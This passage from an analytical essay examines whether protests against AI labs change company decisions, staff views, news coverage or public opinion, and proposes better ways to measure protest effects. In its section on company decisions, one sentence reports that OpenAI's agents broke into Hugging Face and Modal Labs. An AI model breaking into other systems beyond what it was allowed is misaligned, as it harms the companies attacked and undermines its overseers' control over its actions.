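The appeal also argued that there were already enough people "trying to play the inside game", and that outsiders needed to speak more loudly. Trazzi also invited employees to the September march, which was on a Thursday morning, so any who came would probably have had to miss work to protest against their employer.

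### Researchers outside the labs

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Krueger of the nonprofit Evitable, and the Berkeley professor Will Fithian spoke at Stop the AI Race's earlier march, and Trazzi expected them to speak again in July. None of them worked for the companies they were protesting against, so they had less to lose than the employees they hoped to persuade.

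Many more people criticised Anthropic in writing than in person. *The MisAnthropic Statement* had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, while the protest the day after it came out drew a little over 100 people. People could sign from anywhere in about a minute, so the difference does not show that most signatories disapproved of marching.

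People stayed away from the protests for several reasons. Transformer calls the AI safety movement's habit of working behind the scenes an "inside game". Someone with a job at a lab or in government may think that talking privately to a manager or minister does more good than joining a protest, and that being seen at one would make those conversations harder. Whether private persuasion does more good is difficult to test, because people who persuade a company in private seldom say how they did it.

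Some researchers also worried about whom they would be allied with. Transformer reports a long-standing fear that if the movement took up everyday concerns such as jobs, lawmakers would forget about extinction. Alex McCoy, a political campaigner, disagreed and told the magazine that "these are the things that people are feeling right now". An NBC News poll had found that voters viewed AI even more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. McCoy's approach would probably bring in more people, but it is unclear whether they would support a law aimed at superintelligence or only one about jobs.

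Others objected to particular protests. Oliver Habryka objected to the 2024 rally at OpenAI, and Samin objected to the hunger strikes. One participant in the hunger strike debate thought the publicity was worthwhile but disliked that it moved the public image of AI safety closer to Stop AI.

Williams (2026) offers a less flattering explanation in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. Friendships and careers at the labs must make some people reluctant to protest. But the argument does not explain Samin, who had protested at OpenAI himself. It also fits the July march badly, since about half the marchers seem to have been AI safety people.

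### The lockdown at OpenAI

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. An internal message quoted by WIRED said that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The man was Sam Kirchner, one of the group's founders. Just before 11 a.m., someone had called the police about a man making threats near the company's offices in Mission Bay.

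According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices. A recording of police radio included a claim that he might have bought weapons. Later that day, a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of "active threat activity". The company still asked them to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid wearing its logo.

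Stop AI had itself reported Kirchner to the police after the alleged assault that led it to expel him. It said the victim had refused to give Kirchner access to money, and that Kirchner's statements renouncing nonviolence made the victim fear he might get a weapon. The group also warned security staff at the major AI companies, but it said it knew of no specific threat, which is hard to reconcile with what the callers told police. Others' claims about Kirchner remain allegations, and he did not immediately reply to WIRED and was still missing in April 2026.

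PauseAI US condemned all threats and violence, and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Stop AI disavowed Kirchner too, but ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called this "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people feared Kirchner would attack them.

### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. Goldman reported five days later that police suspected a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

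Both protest groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, though he had used their online forums. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him on its public chat server over two years and said none explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after being told that it would.

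Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" could radicalise anxious young people even if nobody called for violence. She accepted that Holly Elmore had never advocated it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment and, at the margins, lead to violence.

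They could both be right. Telling people that everyone may soon die is likely to frighten some of them badly, and a lawful march gives them a way to act on that fear. One suspect and one missing man are too few to show whether the protests make violence more or less likely.

The attack immediately made lawful campaigning harder. Elmore was flying to Washington to prepare a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, people wanted to ask her about the attack instead. She felt PauseAI US was "being really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being linked to the attack. But she thought it made nonviolent protest more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". The attack does not seem to have frightened many people away for long, since the San Francisco march that July was probably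 bigger than the one in March.

Anthropic may have been watching activists more closely by then. That September, Krištopaitytė (2026) published the article *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Its headline describes the system as still in development, while its summary describes it as already tracking activism. Monitoring public posts for threats would be unsurprising after the attack on Altman, but tracking people who only wanted to march would be much harder to defend. The headline and summary don't give enough detail to tell which kind of monitoring is involved.

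### Which protests led to conversations

The table separates responses that journalists reported from those known only through protesters.

| Protest | Response that journalists reported | Response that protesters described |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's hotel talk, May 2023 | Altman argued with students | None beyond this |
| Blockade of OpenAI, February 2025 | Police arrested three people | None known |
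| Mock trial at Google DeepMind, June 2025 | The company defended its testing | None known |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Neither company responded, according to Morgan | Employees stopped to offer support |
| Hunger strike at Anthropic, November 2026 | The company did not immediately answer a reporter | Several employees were sympathetic |
| Blockade of Anthropic, November 2026 | Police made arrests and guarded the entrance | None known |

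Police came to every blockade, as the organisers expected. After an earlier arrest, a judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI, and he was jailed in December 2025 for allegedly violating the order. A protester under such an order has little chance of a friendly talk with employees at the door. OpenAI's lockdown was a response to an alleged threat by one man, not to a protest.

Hunger strikers reported the most conversations with staff, but fasting may have had little to do with this. They sat outside for days or weeks, including working days, while the big marches passed each office on a Saturday, when few employees would have been there. Someone who sat outside a lab with a sign every weekday for a month, without fasting, might have just as many conversations, though nobody seems to have tried it.

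## What the protests changed, and how that can be measured

Finding out whether a protest changed anything requires estimating what would have happened without it. Encouragement from employees doesn't show that it did, because an employee may encourage a hunger striker and then work exactly as before. Hardly anyone seems to have tried to make such an estimate for the protests at AI companies, and most of the available numbers come from the organisers.

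Protests might affect a company's actions, its staff's views, news coverage, public opinion or the law. Each effect needs its own kind of evidence.

| Possible effect | What would be good evidence | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Company decisions | An executive or an internal document naming the protest as a reason | Statements and new practices with other likely causes |
| Staff opinion | Anonymous surveys of employees before and after | Protesters' accounts of conversations |
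| News coverage | Counts of articles before and after, sorted by subject | Organisers' lists of outlets |
| Public opinion | Surveys of the same people before and after, in places with and without a protest | General polls about AI |
| Law | Votes or legal wording that came from campaigners | A letter and a parliamentary debate in Britain |

### Company decisions

Sometimes the target of a protest admits that the protest had an effect. The University of Cambridge cited the cost of security, among other costs, when it dropped its primate centre. No AI executive is known to have made a similar admission.

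Another approach is to compare companies that faced many protests with companies that faced few. The labs talked much more about slowing down in 2026, but so did Elon Musk, whose company activists had marched to only once. He backed Dario Amodei's call within hours. The executives were probably all reacting to the same events. Axios traces the change to a series of alarming disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its own training.

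Axios does not list the marches among the triggers, but it says that sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres led the campaign before the labs' own scientists took it up. Months of slow pressure are also easier to overlook than a break-in.

Share prices are one way to measure pressure on a company without asking its managers. In 342 protests against American companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990, the company's shares did about 1% worse on average, over the 26 days around the protest, than their usual relationship with the market would predict. The gap shrinks to 0.4% when cases with another important event at the company, such as a lawsuit or an acquisition, are excluded. Shares fell more when the protest was about workers or consumers and when the newspaper article was longer, but the number of protesters made no clear difference. Shares fell less if the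 company had already been in the news a lot, perhaps because investors learned little new from the protest.

AI companies are in the news constantly, so investors may not react much to a picket. The calculation also needs many months of earlier share prices, so it can't be done for the protest on Anthropic's first day of trading. Google's shares have a long enough history, but an average over hundreds of protests can't show how a single march affected a company as large as Google.

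### Hassabis's answer at Davos

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said at Davos that he thought he would advocate a joint pause, four months after Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted to get a similar statement from him. How strong is this as evidence that the fast worked?

How strongly Hassabis's answer at Davos suggests that the fast influenced him depends mostly on how likely he was to give that answer anyway. Suppose someone thought before Davos that there was a 10% chance the fast had influenced him. Suppose also that Hassabis had a 90% chance of giving his answer if the fast had influenced him and an 80% chance if it had not.

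In 1,000 such cases, the fast would influence Hassabis in 100, and he would give the answer in 90 of those. He would also give it in 720 of the 900 cases where the fast had no influence. The fast would therefore have played a part in only 90 of the 810 cases with the answer, so hearing the answer should raise the estimated chance that the fast influenced him from 10% to 11%.

| Chance that he would have said it anyway | Estimate before Davos | Estimate after Davos |
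|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |

All these probabilities are invented, but an 80% chance that he would have said it anyway seems closer to the truth than 10%, because Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him directly and he had little to lose by agreeing. At 80%, even someone more optimistic about the fast, starting from an estimate of 50%, would raise it only to 53%.

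The timing adds little evidence that the hunger strike led to the answer, because Trazzi's supporters would have been just as pleased with the same answer in November or March. Hunger strikers also made requests that nobody granted, including all three of Guido Reichstadter's. Looking only at the request that came closest to success makes hunger strikes seem more effective than they are.

The fast could also have given Chang the idea for the question. She could say whether it did, and her answer would be much better evidence than the dates.

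### The lawmakers' letter

PauseAI has a much stronger claim to credit for the letter about Gemini that 60 British lawmakers signed in August 2025. PauseAI wrote the letter, and its volunteers emailed their members of parliament. Without the group, the same politicians would almost certainly not have made the same complaint that month, whereas the Davos result was likely with or without the campaign. But the volunteers could have sent their emails without first staging a mock trial outside Google DeepMind, so the letter is better evidence for the effect of lobbying than of protest.

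The letter's effect on Google is less certain. It probably helped make Google admit to TIME that the UK AI Security Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, because it gave TIME a story and Google a reason to defend itself.

Miller points out that a couple of months after the letter, the institute received Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before its release. This was a real improvement on what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google might well have shared the new model early anyway, since the institute had also examined earlier Gemini models and reporters had been criticising Google since the spring.

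Several of the MPs who had signed the letter also spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss issues without making law. According to Miller, PauseAI UK proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches.

A change in the law would be a stricter test. In June 2026 PauseAI UK was looking for politicians to propose amendments to a cybersecurity bill, including one that would create a way to report to the AI Security Institute cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. That is much less than a pause, but anyone could check whether it was adopted by comparing the group's draft with the final act.

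### What employees think

The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" gives a rough measure of staff opinion at all three labs. By then, activists had protested at least six times at OpenAI, five times at Google and Google DeepMind, and three times at Anthropic. Yet 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's. Google and Google DeepMind together had 199 signers, the fewest of the three labs.

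Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, and three companies are too few for a useful comparison, so the numbers do not show that protests put employees off. They also provide no evidence that protests had persuaded the signers, and the break-in at Hugging Face a week before the statement is a more obvious reason for many of them to sign.

### What large protests did to news and votes

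It is hard to show that a protest changed public opinion, because people tend to protest where opinion is already moving their way. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 Americans joined rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed higher taxes and government spending. The study compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry, so much of the difference in turnout was due to chance.

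Rain cut attendance by about half. In the dry counties, Republicans won about 7% more votes in the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, or about 12 extra votes for each extra protester. To check for coincidence, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain on other days between 1980 and 2008, and no other day gave as large an effect.

The rallies seem to have worked largely by bringing together people who then kept organising. Counties where the weather was dry on the day of the rallies had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers, and roughly twice as many people attended rallies there the next year. Newspapers in dry areas also covered the movement more on the day, but the difference then mostly disappeared until the next big event. In 2010, House members from dry districts took the conservative side on about one more of the 24 votes that a conservative group had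 chosen to score than other members did.

The figure of 12 votes per protester is based on the assumption that rain affected the vote only by keeping people away from the protests. Madestam and colleagues warn that rain may also have affected press coverage directly, in which case each protester added fewer votes.

This is somewhat encouraging for AI campaigners, who also hope that marches will recruit organisers. But the average turnout in a county with a Tea Party rally was 815, and the protesters had a major party ready to take up their cause and an election to work towards. The rallies against AI on 20 October 2026 also took place in dozens of cities on a single day, so researchers could in theory repeat the rain study, but if rain reduced a rally from 24 people to 12, the effect would be too small to detect in a survey of the city.

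In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He compared how the vote changed in counties within 100 miles of a protest with how it changed in similar counties farther away. The Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.6 percentage points near nonviolent protests and fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points near protests that turned violent.

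Wasow also collected 274,950 front-page headlines. Headlines about civil rights rose and fell with nonviolent protests, while headlines about riots followed violent ones. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, a year of huge nonviolent protests.

Nonviolent protesters got the most attention when police or mobs attacked them. Wasow cites a reporter of the time who considered even an unprecedented picket line "a dull story" without bloodshed. In July 2026, San Francisco police escorted the AI marchers through the streets. Reporters' need for drama may help explain why two men on hunger strike in London attracted more of them than a mock trial with dozens of people.

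These results may not apply today, even to protests about race. The political scientist Ryan Enos points out in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed and that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. AI protests are even harder to compare, because neither major American party clearly favors a pause in AI development, so there is no obvious vote share to measure.

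The evidence on news coverage of the AI protests consists mostly of lists of outlets. Miller names MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among those that covered the London march. Such a list cannot show whether readers saw more about the danger of AI than they would have otherwise. Newspapers write about AI every day, so an article about a march may replace another about AI risk.

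### Whether disruptive groups help moderate ones

Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look reasonable by comparison or make everyone who fears AI look extreme. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the experiment on climate change, some people first read about a group that held peaceful marches, and others about one that damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 69.3 out of 100 among those who had read about the peaceful marches and 73.2 among those who had read about the stone-throwing. The group that threw stones lost support.

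The moderate group gained little or nothing when the other group had a radical aim, which was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does little for PauseAI, and only its blockades might help. The blockades are much milder than throwing stones, so their effect could be smaller. Simpson and colleagues also admit that people read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast stronger than it might be in ordinary life.

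Social Change Lab looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Greater awareness was not associated with greater support for climate policies.

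Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published this research in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Brent Simpson also led the online experiments, so the two results are not fully independent. A United Nations climate summit also took place during the same fortnight. Social Change Lab argues that the summit cannot explain why awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth in particular. But someone who started following climate news because of the summit might have heard more about both groups.

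Other researchers have found no such benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment in which reading about actions such as blocking public transport made people less supportive of the activists and of climate policies, and less willing to join the movement. Support for the moderate group did not increase. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruption damaged the activists' image but not support for their cause.

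Disruptive activists usually make themselves less popular, but their effect on other groups is unclear. They can make a moderate group look better only if the public has heard of both and can tell them apart. After the M25 campaign, 92% of those surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Stop AI is surely much less well known. When someone attacked Altman's home, people wanted Holly Elmore of PauseAI US to answer for it, although the suspect had never been a member. Simpson and colleagues expect any benefit to the moderate group to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same.

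None of this research deals with hunger strikes, which are drastic but disrupt nobody.

### The 3.5% rule

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns around the world from 1900 to 2006. Wasow gives the success rates as about 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. Campaigners often mention a rule from the same data, that no campaign failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. Chenoweth has since found exceptions, such as the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011.

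The campaigns in the data mostly aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. A government is in trouble if millions of people stop cooperating, because officials may stop working and soldiers may refuse to shoot. OpenAI can keep training models without the cooperation of most of the population, as long as it has engineers, customers, investors and electricity. A movement that gets millions of people onto the streets is also already very popular, so the large turnout may be a sign that it will win as well as a cause of its success.

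The numbers are also hardly comparable. In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people, 8,000 times as many as marched in London in February 2026. The rule doesn't work for a company's own staff either. Nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees signed the July statement, but signing is much easier than refusing to work, and Anthropic kept building models.

### What the organisers' figures show

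Miller's estimate that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests doubles every seven months depends on whom he counts. About 20 people came to the London protest of May 2024 and about 300 to the march of February 2026, a doubling about every five months. Pull the Plug brought half of the marchers, however, and if only PauseAI's half is counted, attendance doubled about every seven months. But one organiser said that PauseAI's protests in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40 people.

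Even steady growth would not prove that the organisers had caused it. Miller himself expects the movement to grow mainly because progress in AI will frighten more people, who will then look for something to join. If he is right, attendance measures public fear at least as much as the organisers' skill.

Costs are just as hard to measure. PauseAI UK spends around £100,000 a year. Dividing that by PauseAI's 150 or so marchers in London gives about £670 each, but the true figure must be much lower because the money also paid for the group's staff and other campaigns. No separate budget for the march is available.

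One volunteer who handed out leaflets guessed that between a quarter and a half of the people they met were open to the idea that AI might cause extinction, and that most of the others were more interested in subjects like unemployment and deepfakes. These conversations give some evidence of public opinion, but people who stop to talk to a stranger about AI are not a random sample.

Small protests might also help a movement prepare for larger ones, a benefit that nobody can measure yet. Some campaigners argue that big protests usually follow a shock, and that a movement needs to be ready when it comes. They cite Germany, where a strong environmental movement helped to organise mass protests after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. If they are right, a survey in the week after a picket would miss most of what the picket achieved.

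### A better study

Campaigners could learn much more from their next march if they planned how to measure its effects first. Before announcing it, they would write down every demand, with a deadline and a definition of success, and store the list where they could not change it later. Elliot Callender did part of this by publishing eight conditions during his hunger strike, though without deadlines. Independent forecasters would then estimate how likely each demand was to be met without the march, a probability that people have to guess in the Davos case.

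Organisers could next choose ten similar cities where they were able to hold a march, and pick five at random to have one. Random selection would serve the same purpose as rain in the Tea Party study, because the choice of cities would not depend on where people were already worried about AI. A polling company would ask the same people in all ten cities, shortly before the marches and again two weeks later, whether they had heard of a march, how dangerous they thought AI was and whether they supported a pause. A big AI story in the meantime would also shift opinion in the cities without marches, and the researchers could subtract that shift.

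The survey would have to be large. The simplest version would compare one city that has a march with one that does not. If opinion starts evenly split and seven in eight people give the same answer both times, researchers would need about 800 people in each city to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 4,900 in each for a two-point difference.

A march of 300 people might have a smaller effect than that. If 5% of a city's residents heard about it and a fifth of those changed their minds, citywide opinion would move by only one percentage point. An online experiment would be a cheaper way to begin. Researchers could show a real news report about a march to half the participants, chosen at random, and an unrelated report to the other half. This would measure how persuasive the coverage was, and the city surveys would measure how many people had seen any.

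To measure a protest's effect on news coverage, researchers would choose the newspapers and search terms in advance and count articles for four weeks before and after the protest. They should count articles about extinction separately from those about jobs or data centres, since a march can get plenty of publicity for something other than its main demand. Employees would be harder to study. Researchers could contact them outside work and promise anonymity, but those who replied would probably be the ones who already cared.

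The organisers would also have to agree at the start to publish the results, even if the march had changed nothing.

Randomly assigning people to go on hunger strike would be unethical. Campaigners could still record the demands and forecasts before a strike, and afterwards list everyone who replied and the executives who did not.
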